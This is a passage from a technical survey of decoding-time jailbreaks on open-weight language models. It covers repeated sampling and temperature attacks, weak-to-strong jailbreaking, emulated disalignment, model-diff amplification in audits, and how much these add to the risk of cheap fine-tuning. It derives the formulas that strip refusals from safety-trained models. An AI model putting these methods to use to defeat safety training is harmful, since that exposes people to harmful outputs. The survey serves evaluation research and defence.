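The attack also did better than GCG in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, succeeding on 89 percent of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31 percent for GCG. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, pointed out that the 89 percent was based on the most harmful of 392 answers per request, eight under each of the 49 settings, while GCG's 31 percent was based on a single answer. A figure like 89 percent can therefore combine two effects, since some settings may make each answer more likely to be harmful, and drawing many answers gives the attacker more chances under any setting.

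The second effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case. If every answer has the same probability $p$ of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that fails 2 percent of the time would look fairly safe in a test that sent each request once. Over 49 tries, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.98^{49}$, or about 63 percent. Running the 49 settings both with and without a system prompt gives 98 tries and an 86 percent chance. After 392 tries, the chance is above 99.9 percent. These chances would be the same if every answer were sampled at the default setting.

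Temperature can also change the odds of a single try. Suppose that an answer can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and write $P_T$ for the chance of complying at temperature $T$. Since temperature divides the logits,

$$\frac{P_T}{1-P_T}=\left(\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases a 0.1 percent chance of complying to about 3 percent. Over 49 tries, the chance of at least one compliant opening rises from 5 to 78 percent. For a request that the model usually answers, the same change lowers a 90 percent chance of complying to 75 percent. Because a higher temperature moves both kinds of request toward even odds, the average compliance rate over a test set may hardly change.

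Top-k and top-p can remove the compliant opening altogether. If a refusal has 99.9 percent of the probability, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the refusal, so sampling again always gives the same result. A developer who tested only under that setting would measure a failure rate of zero, which might not hold under any other. This case best fits Huang and colleagues' diagnosis.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models to find out which effect mattered more. They collected 49 answers to each MaliciousInstruct request under each of the original settings, and added two higher temperatures. On the larger model, single answers succeeded about 20 percent of the time under nearly every setting, and the rate rose only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as temperature, top-k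 or top-p increased. On the smaller model, the success rate for single answers rose more clearly with temperature.

The larger model's average success rate stayed flat because changes in opposite directions offset each other. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to a small positive chance for others, much as in the two-opening calculation. With many tries, a small chance is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that the attack's gains came from combining settings that increase randomness with many samples, and that the settings alone did little. A test with one answer per request would therefore have given about the same average for that model under most settings, and would have missed how many requests could eventually succeed.

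### Why the formula overstates the risk

The formula for repeated tries assumes one failure rate for all requests. In practice, models fail more often on some requests than on others, and this changes the result even if separate answers to the same request are independent. The table compares two imaginary models that each fail 2 percent of the time on average. The first fails at that rate on every request. The second fails 20 percent of the time on a tenth of the requests and almost never on the rest.

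| Tries per request | Same rate on every request | Failures concentrated in a tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 49 | 63% | 10% |
| 98 | 86% | 10% |

Real models fall between these extremes. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled answers to 100 unmodified harmful requests from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The success rate was 46 percent with 50 tries per request and 65 percent with 1,000. If every try had the same chance of success for every request, a rate of 46 percent after 50 tries would have risen to almost 100 percent after 1,000.

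*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the expected success rate is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

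where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero. With $\alpha=0.2$, for example, doubling the number of tries reduces the share of requests that still resist by only about 13 percent.

Researchers disagree about how regular this growth is. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that also makes a random change to the request at each try. They found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries, and used this relationship to forecast results from a tenth as many samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and suggests that a faster rise reported at very large numbers of tries may come from the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible because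 the end of the curve depends on the few hardest requests in the set. Forecasts far beyond the number of tries in the data therefore deserve caution.

The 49 settings may also amount to fewer than 49 separate attempts, because a model gives nearly the same answer each time at very low temperatures or with very strict top-k or top-p cutoffs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of draws. In its own main experiments, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

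### Temperature and refusal in newer models

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Larsen generated five answers per request at each of four temperatures, using different random seeds, and a Claude model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. But compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent. The models became less predictable without becoming more compliant on average, as the larger Llama 2 model had at most settings.

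Some of these label changes are not caused by sampling. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change it. The judge also added some changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and for 9 of those requests the judge gave the identical answers different labels.

Raising the temperature works as an attack only up to a point, because the text becomes incoherent. In Beyer and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, success over 1,000 tries peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it. Newer sampling methods weaken this protection by adjusting the cutoff for unlikely tokens to the model's uncertainty at each step, which keeps the text coherent at high temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used such cutoffs at temperature 2 on seven open-weight models,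 including 2026 models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 families. They drew ten samples for each request that a model had refused under greedy decoding.

On average, a single sample was still a coherent refusal 91.9 percent of the time. Yet 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused requests, depending on the model, got a coherent answer other than a refusal at least once in ten samples. If every request had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57 percent would lose it at least once in ten. The observed share is lower partly because incoherent text counted as a lost refusal but not as a coherent answer, and the rest of the gap presumably reflects differences between requests. None of these percentages is an attack success rate, since an answer other than a refusal need not be harmful and some of the refused requests were innocent.

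Howard and colleagues also looked at how Qwen 2.5, the oldest of the Qwen models, lost its refusals. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals in one test set began with the same few words. At temperature 2, 43 percent of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. This fits the shallow-alignment view, since sampling gives the model many chances to miss the opening of a refusal.

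Drawing more samples can also change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues used GCG suffixes to attack a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The Gemma model resisted better than Llama when they sampled one answer per request, but worse when they sampled 50, because it was more prone to rare, severe failures.

### What a success rate has to state

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. The success rate had been zero with one answer per request, but with 100 answers it was 100 percent if success meant that at least one answer contained no stock refusal phrase. It was 80 percent according to the classifier from Huang and colleagues' study, and 50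 percent according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. One of the researchers also read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42 percent.

The default settings were enough to produce this result, which counts against the idea that unusual settings are the main problem. The result also shows how repeated sampling magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, its errors are independent, and each request is sampled 100 times, it will flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests even if every answer is harmless. Some answers that passed the looser tests were incoherent text containing words from the request.

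A success rate therefore means little without the sampling settings, the system prompt, the number of answers per request and the rule for combining them. "Ten percent" could mean that a tenth of all answers were harmful, or that a tenth of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. Readers also need to know what counted as success and how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, because a judge that is accurate overall can still skew comparisons between them.

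Attacks that use many tries should be compared with the same number of tries without the attack, as Struppek and colleagues did in their prefill tests. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend this baseline, along with a curve showing how the success rate grows with the number of tries. The curve would distinguish a model that almost never fails on any request from one that fails often on a few, which a single rate cannot do. A single rate is also a weak basis for comparing attacks or for judging whether Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy, training on answers generated under many settings, has worked.

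Research practice remains uneven. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports tests at temperature 0, chosen to make the results reproducible and remove sampling variance. This is reasonable for comparing other conditions, but it leaves out the variation that an attacker would exploit by sampling repeatedly. None of these studies surveyed developers' own safety reports, so they don't show whether developers now publish failure rates for repeated sampling.

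## The view that comparing models' probabilities exposes what alignment changed

Forcing words and sampling repeatedly both work on a single model. Someone who has versions of a model from before and after safety training can also compare their next-token probabilities to see which tokens the training made more or less likely. Two attacks that appeared within weeks of each other in early 2024 use such comparisons to undo the training.

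These attacks suggest another reason alignment fails. On this view, alignment is a difference between two probability distributions, so anyone who can see both can measure the difference, apply it to another model or reverse it. How far into an answer the training reaches, and which settings developers tested it under, would then matter less.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, Zhao and colleagues used a pair of small models to change the output of a much larger aligned one. One of the small models is safe, and the other is a copy that they fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers. At each step, the attack multiplies the large model's probability for every token $v$ by the ratio between the two small models' probabilities for it:

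$$\tilde{P}(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{large}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(v)}{P_{\text{safe}}(v)}\right)^{a}$$

Every distribution depends on the request and the answer so far, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The exponent $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Written in log-probabilities, the formula is the same sum that DExperts and proxy-tuning use, with an unsafe model as the expert.

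Suppose an answer can begin only by refusing or complying. The table shows the formula applied to invented probabilities, with $a=1$.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Large aligned model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Small safe model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ratio, unsafe to safe | 0.11 | 9 |
| Large model times ratio | 0.106 | 0.450 |
| After rescaling | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The large model's chance of complying rises from 5 to 81 percent. The small models multiply its odds of complying by 9 divided by 0.11, or about 81, whatever those odds were. With an exponent of $a$, the factor is $81^a$. If the large model had complied only once in a thousand tries, the same pair would raise its chance to about 7.5 percent at $a=1$ and 87 percent at $a=2$. A firmer refusal therefore requires a larger exponent, but the odds of complying are never zero, because the softmax gives every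 token a nonzero probability.

When the two small models agree, the ratio is 1 and the large model's prediction is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues had found that the distributions of safe and unsafe models grow closer as a harmful answer goes on, so they expected the small models to matter mostly at the start and the large model to write the rest. They called the method an automated variant of prefill. Its advantage over a fixed prefill is that the small models keep running. If the large model turns back toward a refusal partway through, and the small safe model would also refuse, the ratio moves away from 1 and adjusts the large model's prediction again.

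### How well the steering works

Zhao and colleagues made the unsafe helper from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used both 7-billion-parameter models to steer the 70-billion-parameter version. The large model's attack success rate rose from 0.2 to 99.2 percent on the AdvBench requests and from zero to 100 percent on MaliciousInstruct. A system prompt made almost no difference. The two helpers together have a fifth of the target's parameters, so the attack adds about 20 percent to the computation needed for an ordinary answer.

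The attack also reached at least 99 percent on models from three other families, but only the Llama 2 models had much safety training to overcome. Without the attack, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model complied with 85.0 percent of the AdvBench requests, InternLM's 20-billion-parameter model with 92.1 percent and Baichuan2's 13-billion-parameter model with 67.7 percent.

The small unsafe model alone also succeeded on 96.5 percent of the AdvBench requests, so the combination's high success rate does not show whether the large model contributed anything. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings provide some evidence that it did. The answers averaged 3.47 for the small unsafe model, 4.07 for the steered 70-billion-parameter model and 1.00 for the same large model without steering.

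Zhao and colleagues also compared the wording of the small unsafe model's answers and the steered model's answers. The overlap was low, at about 0.16 on BLEU, a translation metric that runs from 0 to 1. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.79. They took the low overlap as a sign that the large model was not copying the small one. But two samples from the same model can also differ a good deal in wording, so Zhao and colleagues should also have compared the small model's answers with one another.

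The attack succeeded less often with weaker helpers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had made by cutting down a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it succeeded on 74.0 percent of the AdvBench requests. That is still a high rate for a pair of helpers that together have 3.7 percent of the target's parameters.

The rate fell much further, to 35.7 percent, when Zhao and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter base model as the unsafe helper without fine-tuning it on harmful answers. The formula suggests why. The difference between a small base model and its chat version is roughly the reverse of what chat training added. Adding that difference to a large chat model at $a=1$ removes the effect of the training and leaves something like a large base model, which has not learned to refuse or to help. A helper fine-tuned on harmful answers pushes the large model well beyond base-model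 behavior, toward complying with harmful requests.

GPT-4's ratings don't quite fit this picture. They averaged 3.36 for the attack with the base model as helper, not far below the 4.07 with the fine-tuned one. Either many of the answers counted as failures were harmful anyway, or the average covers only the successes.

A correction from a pair of small models doesn't always suit a large model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the reverse of this attack, using a small, safe model to make a large one safer. Plain arithmetic on the two models' probabilities made the large model refuse too often, largely because the models differ so much in capacity. Overcorrection would presumably matter less to an attacker, as long as the text stays coherent.

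### Deriving emulated disalignment

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker doesn't need the unsafe model, only a base model and its aligned version. Many developers publish both. The method's derivation starts from the theory behind emulated fine-tuning. Several of the researchers also worked on Weak-to-Strong Search.

In that theory, alignment multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, with $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the price of moving away from the base model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

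$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the request $x$ but not on the answer $y$, so it doesn't affect how answers to the same request compare, and the log ratio can stand in for the reward. If alignment made one answer a hundred times less likely and another ten times more likely, the log ratios are about −4.6 and 2.3, and the training evidently favored the second answer. An attacker can compute these ratios without access to the developer's reward model or training data.

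Zhou and colleagues checked whether the log ratio behaves like a safety score. They took harmful requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which people had marked the better of two answers, and found the ratio tended to be lower for the harmful answers in all four model families they tested. They plotted only the lowest 15 percent of scores, so the plots show that very low scores are a sign of harm but give less evidence about higher scores.

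The next step is to reverse the goal. Write $\hat{r}$ for the log ratio, and suppose that someone trained the base model to make this reward as small as possible, again with a penalty for moving too far. The training would maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-a\,\hat{r}(x,y)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $a$ is a positive number that sets how much the reversed reward counts. This is the same kind of problem as before, so it has the same kind of solution:

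$$\pi_{\text{dis}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-a\hat{r}(x,y)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+a}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)^{a}}$$

The training is unnecessary because the right-hand side contains only the two existing models. Setting $a$ to zero gives the base model, and setting it to −1 gives the aligned one. Positive values extrapolate beyond the base model to one that prefers whatever alignment discouraged.

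Up to here the algebra is exact, but it concerns complete answers, and a language model has to choose one token at a time. Choosing the first token correctly would mean adding up the scores of every answer that could follow it, which is not feasible. Zhou and colleagues instead applied the formula separately at each step:

$$P_{\text{dis}}(v)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{base}}(v)^{1+a}}{P_{\text{align}}(v)^{a}}$$

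This is an approximation because it judges each token only by how the two models rate that token. Suppose an innocent-looking word usually leads to a sentence that alignment strongly discouraged. The exact formula would give the word extra weight because of what follows it, while the step-by-step version would not. Zhou and colleagues note that the theory puts only a loose bound on the resulting loss, so they rely on experiments to show that the method works.

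Emulated disalignment is closely related to weak-to-strong jailbreaking. If an attacker uses the aligned model as both the large model and the small safe one, and the base model as the unsafe one, the weak-to-strong formula with an exponent of $1+a$ becomes the formula above. The main practical difference is that Zhao and colleagues trained a model to supply the unsafe direction, whereas Zhou and colleagues obtained it by extrapolating from the aligned model past the base model.

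### What the reversed models produced

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of user requests, each with 200 harmful requests and 200 safe ones. They labeled the answers automatically with OpenAI's moderation tool, which evaluates only the answer, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also takes the request into account. To give the attack a better starting point, they used a system prompt that told the base model to be malicious. They gave the same instruction to the base and aligned models when testing each alone.

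They also applied the formula to the base model alone, contrasting its predictions under the malicious prompt with its predictions under a benign one. This comparison shows how much of the effect comes from contrast in general rather than from the aligned model. The table gives the average share of answers labeled harmful across both tools and both kinds of request.

| Family | Base model | Aligned model | Base model contrasted with itself | Base model contrasted with aligned model |
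|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 5.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say the method doubles the harmfulness of the base models, and the actual increases range from 1.6 to 2.1 times. The aligned model accounts for part of each increase. For Llama 2, contrasting two prompts raises the harmfulness rate by 6.7 points, and replacing the benign prompt with the aligned model adds another 9. For Alpaca, two-thirds of the increase occurs without an aligned model.

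The averages also mix two different effects. On harmful requests, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers about 32 percent of the time and the combination about 46 percent. On safe requests, the rate rose more, from about 11 to 28 percent. In one example, an innocent question about Thanksgiving food got a hateful rant in reply. Harmful answers to safe requests are of little use to someone who wants help with a crime.

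In theory, reversing a safety reward should not have this effect on safe requests. It should mainly make the answers less helpful. Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to the malicious system prompt, under which the model tends to produce a few harmful words early on. Both models then continue from text that includes those words, which in effect turns the safe request into a harmful one.

Both attacks combine probabilities token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. If one model has a single token for "butterfly" and another builds the word from two, their probabilities can't be matched up and multiplied. The models therefore usually come from the same family, but some families share a vocabulary, including Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca. This let Zhou and colleagues pair the base model of one with the aligned model of another. Both groups suggested that existing methods for matching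 tokens between vocabularies might extend their attacks, but neither tested this. The attacks also need the probabilities themselves, which are easy to get from open-weight models but harder to get through a closed interface.

### Whether stronger alignment backfires

Zhou and colleagues argue in *Emulated Disalignment* that safety alignment may backfire, because the more effort a developer puts into making a model safe, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing it. They conclude that developers should reconsider openly releasing even aligned models.

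To test the idea, the researchers used Anthropic's dataset to train seven aligned versions of one base model, with increasingly strong safety training, and seven harmful versions with the same rewards reversed. They then applied emulated disalignment to each aligned version and used a separately trained reward model to score the answers to harmful requests.

Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version was. The reversed models also scored as more harmful than those that Zhou and colleagues had trained to be harmful, even though reversal only approximates such training. This pattern did not hold for the most strongly aligned models, whose reversed versions were much less harmful than the directly trained models and tended to give answers too short to contain much.

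The theory offers less support for the backfire claim than it seems to. Substituting the ideal aligned model into the formula for the reversed one gives

$$\pi_{\text{dis}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-a\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The strength of the alignment, $1/\beta$, and the attacker's exponent, $a$, appear only as the product $a/\beta$, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. In the ideal case, stronger alignment doesn't let an attacker achieve anything new, because a larger exponent would have had the same effect on a weakly aligned model. The experiment is consistent with this in one respect, since the most strongly aligned models needed smaller exponents.

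Real models are not ideal, and a larger exponent magnifies every difference between the two models, including accidental ones. Strong safety training could still help the attacker by making the safety-related part of the difference stand out. Experiments that mixed model families weakly support this. Zhou and colleagues combined the Llama 2 base model with three aligned models at one fixed exponent. The reversal was most harmful with the Llama 2 chat model, at 42.2 percent, followed by Vicuna at 41.3 and Beaver, the aligned member of the Alpaca family, at 31.8. The three models ranked in the same order for how well they had resisted the malicious prompt. But the Llama 2 chat model scored less than one percentage point above Vicuna, even though its developers had trained it for safety much more deliberately.

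The attacker must also have the base model. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama 2 base model complied with most harmful instructions without any attack, so someone who wants a model without safety training can use that one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their work as a way to make base models more harmful, not only as a way to get past the safety training of aligned ones. The danger that alignment adds is the increase over the base model, which was about 14 points for Llama 2 on harmful requests. Some of that increase came from the contrast between prompts.

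The increase also measures how often two classifiers flagged an answer. It doesn't show that the reversed model contained any dangerous information that the base model lacked, or that it gave more useful instructions. The results are therefore a better reason to consider what a base model and its aligned version can do together than to worry that safety training itself makes a model dangerous.

### Why too much contrast fails

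Chat training teaches a model to answer the question and stay on topic, so it suppresses irrelevant and garbled text, often more strongly than it suppresses compliance with harmful requests. Much of what alignment made less likely was therefore bad writing, which undermines the assumption, used in reversing alignment, that all of it was harmful.

An invented example with three possible next tokens shows the consequence. One token begins a refusal, one begins to comply and one is irrelevant. Alignment makes the compliant token about 14 times less likely, but it makes the irrelevant token 100 times less likely.

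| | Refusal | Compliance | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 95% | 4.99% | 0.01% |
| Base model ($a=0$) | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Reversed, $a=0.5$ | 5.9% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| Reversed, $a=1$ | 0.9% | 89.7% | 9.4% |
| Reversed, $a=2$ | 0.01% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| Reversed, $a=3$ | about 0 | 15.4% | 84.6% |

A little contrast removes most refusals and makes compliance more likely. Further contrast has almost no refusals left to remove, and it favors the irrelevant token because alignment discouraged that token most. Even a 3.5 percent chance is large if it recurs at every step. The formula also lacks the cutoff that Li and colleagues added to contrastive decoding to exclude very unlikely tokens.

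In all four model families, the share of harmful answers first rose and then fell as the exponent increased. The same happened with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the examples Zhou and colleagues give, answers became repetitive as the exponent grew, then broke down into strings of symbols or malformed links. They compare this to the drop in a model's real quality when ordinary training optimizes it too hard for an imperfect reward.

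If this explanation is right, reversal should work best when the two models differ in safety and little else. The Alpaca pair comes closest to this, because its base model already followed instructions and the aligned version added safety training. This pair tolerated a much larger exponent than the others and produced the highest rate of harmful answers, 57.6 percent. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking may also benefit, because its two helper models differ only by a round of fine-tuning on harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness kept rising with the exponent over the range they tried.

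The failure on the most strongly aligned models probably has a similar cause. Stronger training makes the log ratios larger, which has the same effect as a larger exponent, so a setting that works on a moderately aligned model is too strong for a strongly aligned one. Zhou and colleagues suspect another cause. Making an answer as harmful as possible may require coordinating choices across the whole answer, which a token-by-token method can't do. The short answers fit either explanation. An aligned model rarely stops after a few words, so the reversal could make a token that ends the answer too likely.

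A developer can't count on this failure for protection, though, because an attacker can lower the exponent.

### The same arithmetic in newer audits

The closest tests on newer models use the arithmetic to look for rare faults. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) applied the formula from emulated disalignment to Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025. They wanted to measure how often the model writes insecure code after being trained to avoid it. One failure was so rare that it usually didn't appear in 2,000 samples. After they reversed the training, it appeared in 124 of 1,024 samples.

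The failure rate climbed with the exponent and then leveled off near its maximum. Reichherzer and colleagues also found that the same exponent had different effects on different fine-tuned versions of the model. The curves for six versions lined up only when they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model. This is a reason not to compare exponents across attacks or assume that a small one means a weak intervention. Three of the six versions had been trained to write insecure code instead of avoiding it, and these had moved further from the base model after the same amount of training. This is consistent with the advantage Zhao and colleagues got from a helper trained to be harmful.

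Auditors can also use the comparison to exaggerate what training changed instead of undoing it. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a test on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the model refused one mildly harmful request in all 50,000 tries. After the full round, it complied about once in 100 tries. When only 5 percent of the training was complete, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but exaggerating the small change up to that point made the model comply once in 25 tries. Goodfire warns that the method can't measure how common a behavior is, since it makes everything it finds look more frequent.

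*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) estimates the rate of rare failures in Qwen 3 4B by mixing it with a less safe variant in several proportions and extrapolating to the original model. *Diff Mining* uses logit differences to list the tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely, and finds that these tokens reveal what a model was trained on even when the input text is unrelated to that training.

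All of this supports the idea that comparing probabilities shows what training changed, but isolating the one change that matters is harder. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticizes earlier comparisons between fine-tuned models and their base versions for failing to isolate it.

Reichherzer and colleagues also found that a reversed model doesn't always fail in the way the original does. For 12 measurements on longer pieces of code, they checked what share of the insecure programs found by ordinary sampling also appeared after the reversal. The share was at least 90 percent in seven cases and 12 percent or less in three, including two where it was zero. In those three cases, the reversed model wrote insecure code that was mostly different from what the trained model occasionally writes. If the same holds for harmful answers, some of what emulated disalignment produces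 is new behavior created by the arithmetic rather than behavior that alignment had hidden in the model.

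## Whether these attacks add to what fine-tuning and prompting already allow

Most people who can change how a model picks its tokens have downloaded the model, so they have other ways to get harmful answers. They can fine-tune it on harmful examples, edit its weights so it no longer refuses, search for a prompt that works, or look for an uncensored copy someone else has made. An attack that succeeds 99 percent of the time adds little if one of these would have worked as well for about the same money.

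The literature on open-weight models uses the term "marginal risk" for the increase in risk over existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by how much a model's release raises or lowers a given risk relative to closed models and other technologies. The same test works for an attack, but the baseline is a model that has already been released. A new attack may add almost nothing because the model was already easy to misuse, so an attack's low marginal risk is not a good argument for releasing the model.

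### The case that the added risk is small

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) presents an attack that uses the link between refusal and a single direction in a model's activations to edit the weights. The edited model stops refusing but stays coherent. According to the paper, the attack "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking a model but doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing it.

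Fine-tuning is also cheap. Zhao and colleagues presented weak-to-strong jailbreaking as a way around fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they described as resource-intensive. A few months earlier, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) had described doing exactly that with one graphics processor and less than $200, including the cost of making the training data. The technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that a layer that computed $Wx$ now computes

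$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 together hold about 131,000. The trained part is a small file that anyone can download and add to the model, so only one person has to pay for the training.

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking still requires fine-tuning, though only of a 7-billion-parameter model. This saves at most part of the $200, and the attack adds about 20 percent to the computation for every answer. If cost is proportional to computation, an attacker who would otherwise spend $1,000 on generating answers spends another $200, which cancels the saving. The attack doesn't reduce memory use either. Its three models have 84 billion parameters in total and take up about 84 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while low-rank adaptation of the large model needs around 70 to 80 gigabytes at the same precision.

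*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the processor time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The estimate compares models of the same ability but different sizes. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation to a 65-billion-parameter model, and the target ability is that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Part of the fall therefore comes from small models becoming as capable as older large ones, so the estimate doesn't mean that anyone can remove safety training from a very large model in minutes.

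Many attackers wouldn't need to train anything, because they could download a model whose safeguards have already been removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. In FAR.AI's study of prefill attacks, Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available uncensored version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write the openings for 20 of their 23 strategies.

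### The case that cheaper attacks matter

The argument that these attacks do add something depends on the target model's size. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier attacks are hard to run on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their own attack adds proportionally less computation as the target grows, so two 8-billion-parameter helpers would add only about 4 percent to the work of running a 405-billion-parameter model. They also used the same unsafe helper to steer both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. In principle it could steer any later model with the same vocabulary, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each release.

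Zhou and colleagues stress that an attack spreads easily when it involves no training. They therefore dispute a claim in Meta's Llama 2 paper that releasing models openly will benefit society on balance if developers do it safely. Prefill is even easier. Struppek and colleagues observe that it takes very little code and that several commercial services accept it, so an attacker may not need the hardware to run a large model.

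Ready-made prompts were a poor substitute for decoding-time attacks on the 2023 models. Zhao and colleagues tried three published jailbreak prompts on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the prompts succeeded on only 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the AdvBench requests. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the same prompts succeeded on 25 to 32 percent.

The attack is worthwhile only if the steered large model gives more harmful answers than the small unsafe model does alone. GPT-4's ratings on AdvBench suggested that it does. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result on SALAD-Bench, a broader set of requests, using a separately trained model to score harmfulness. The average score was 2.29 for the unsafe 7-billion-parameter model, 3.11 for the steered 13-billion-parameter model and 3.32 for the steered 70-billion-parameter model, so most of the gain came with the step from 7 to 13 billion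 parameters. Success rates hardly differed, at 95 to 97 percent.

How much that gain matters depends on what open models can do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. There is little direct evidence for or against harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to say how much open models add to the risk from existing technology.

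### Cost and effectiveness side by side

The first four rows of the table come from Zhao and colleagues' tests of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on AdvBench. The other rows come from different models and tests, named in the success column.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra computation per answer | Success | GPT-4 harm rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
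| Optimized suffix | Weights, for gradients | About 1,000 forward and 100 backward passes | Almost none | 56.2% | 3.15 | Slow search |
| Best temperature | Sampling settings | None | About ten answers instead of one | 80.3% | 1.75 | Weak answers |
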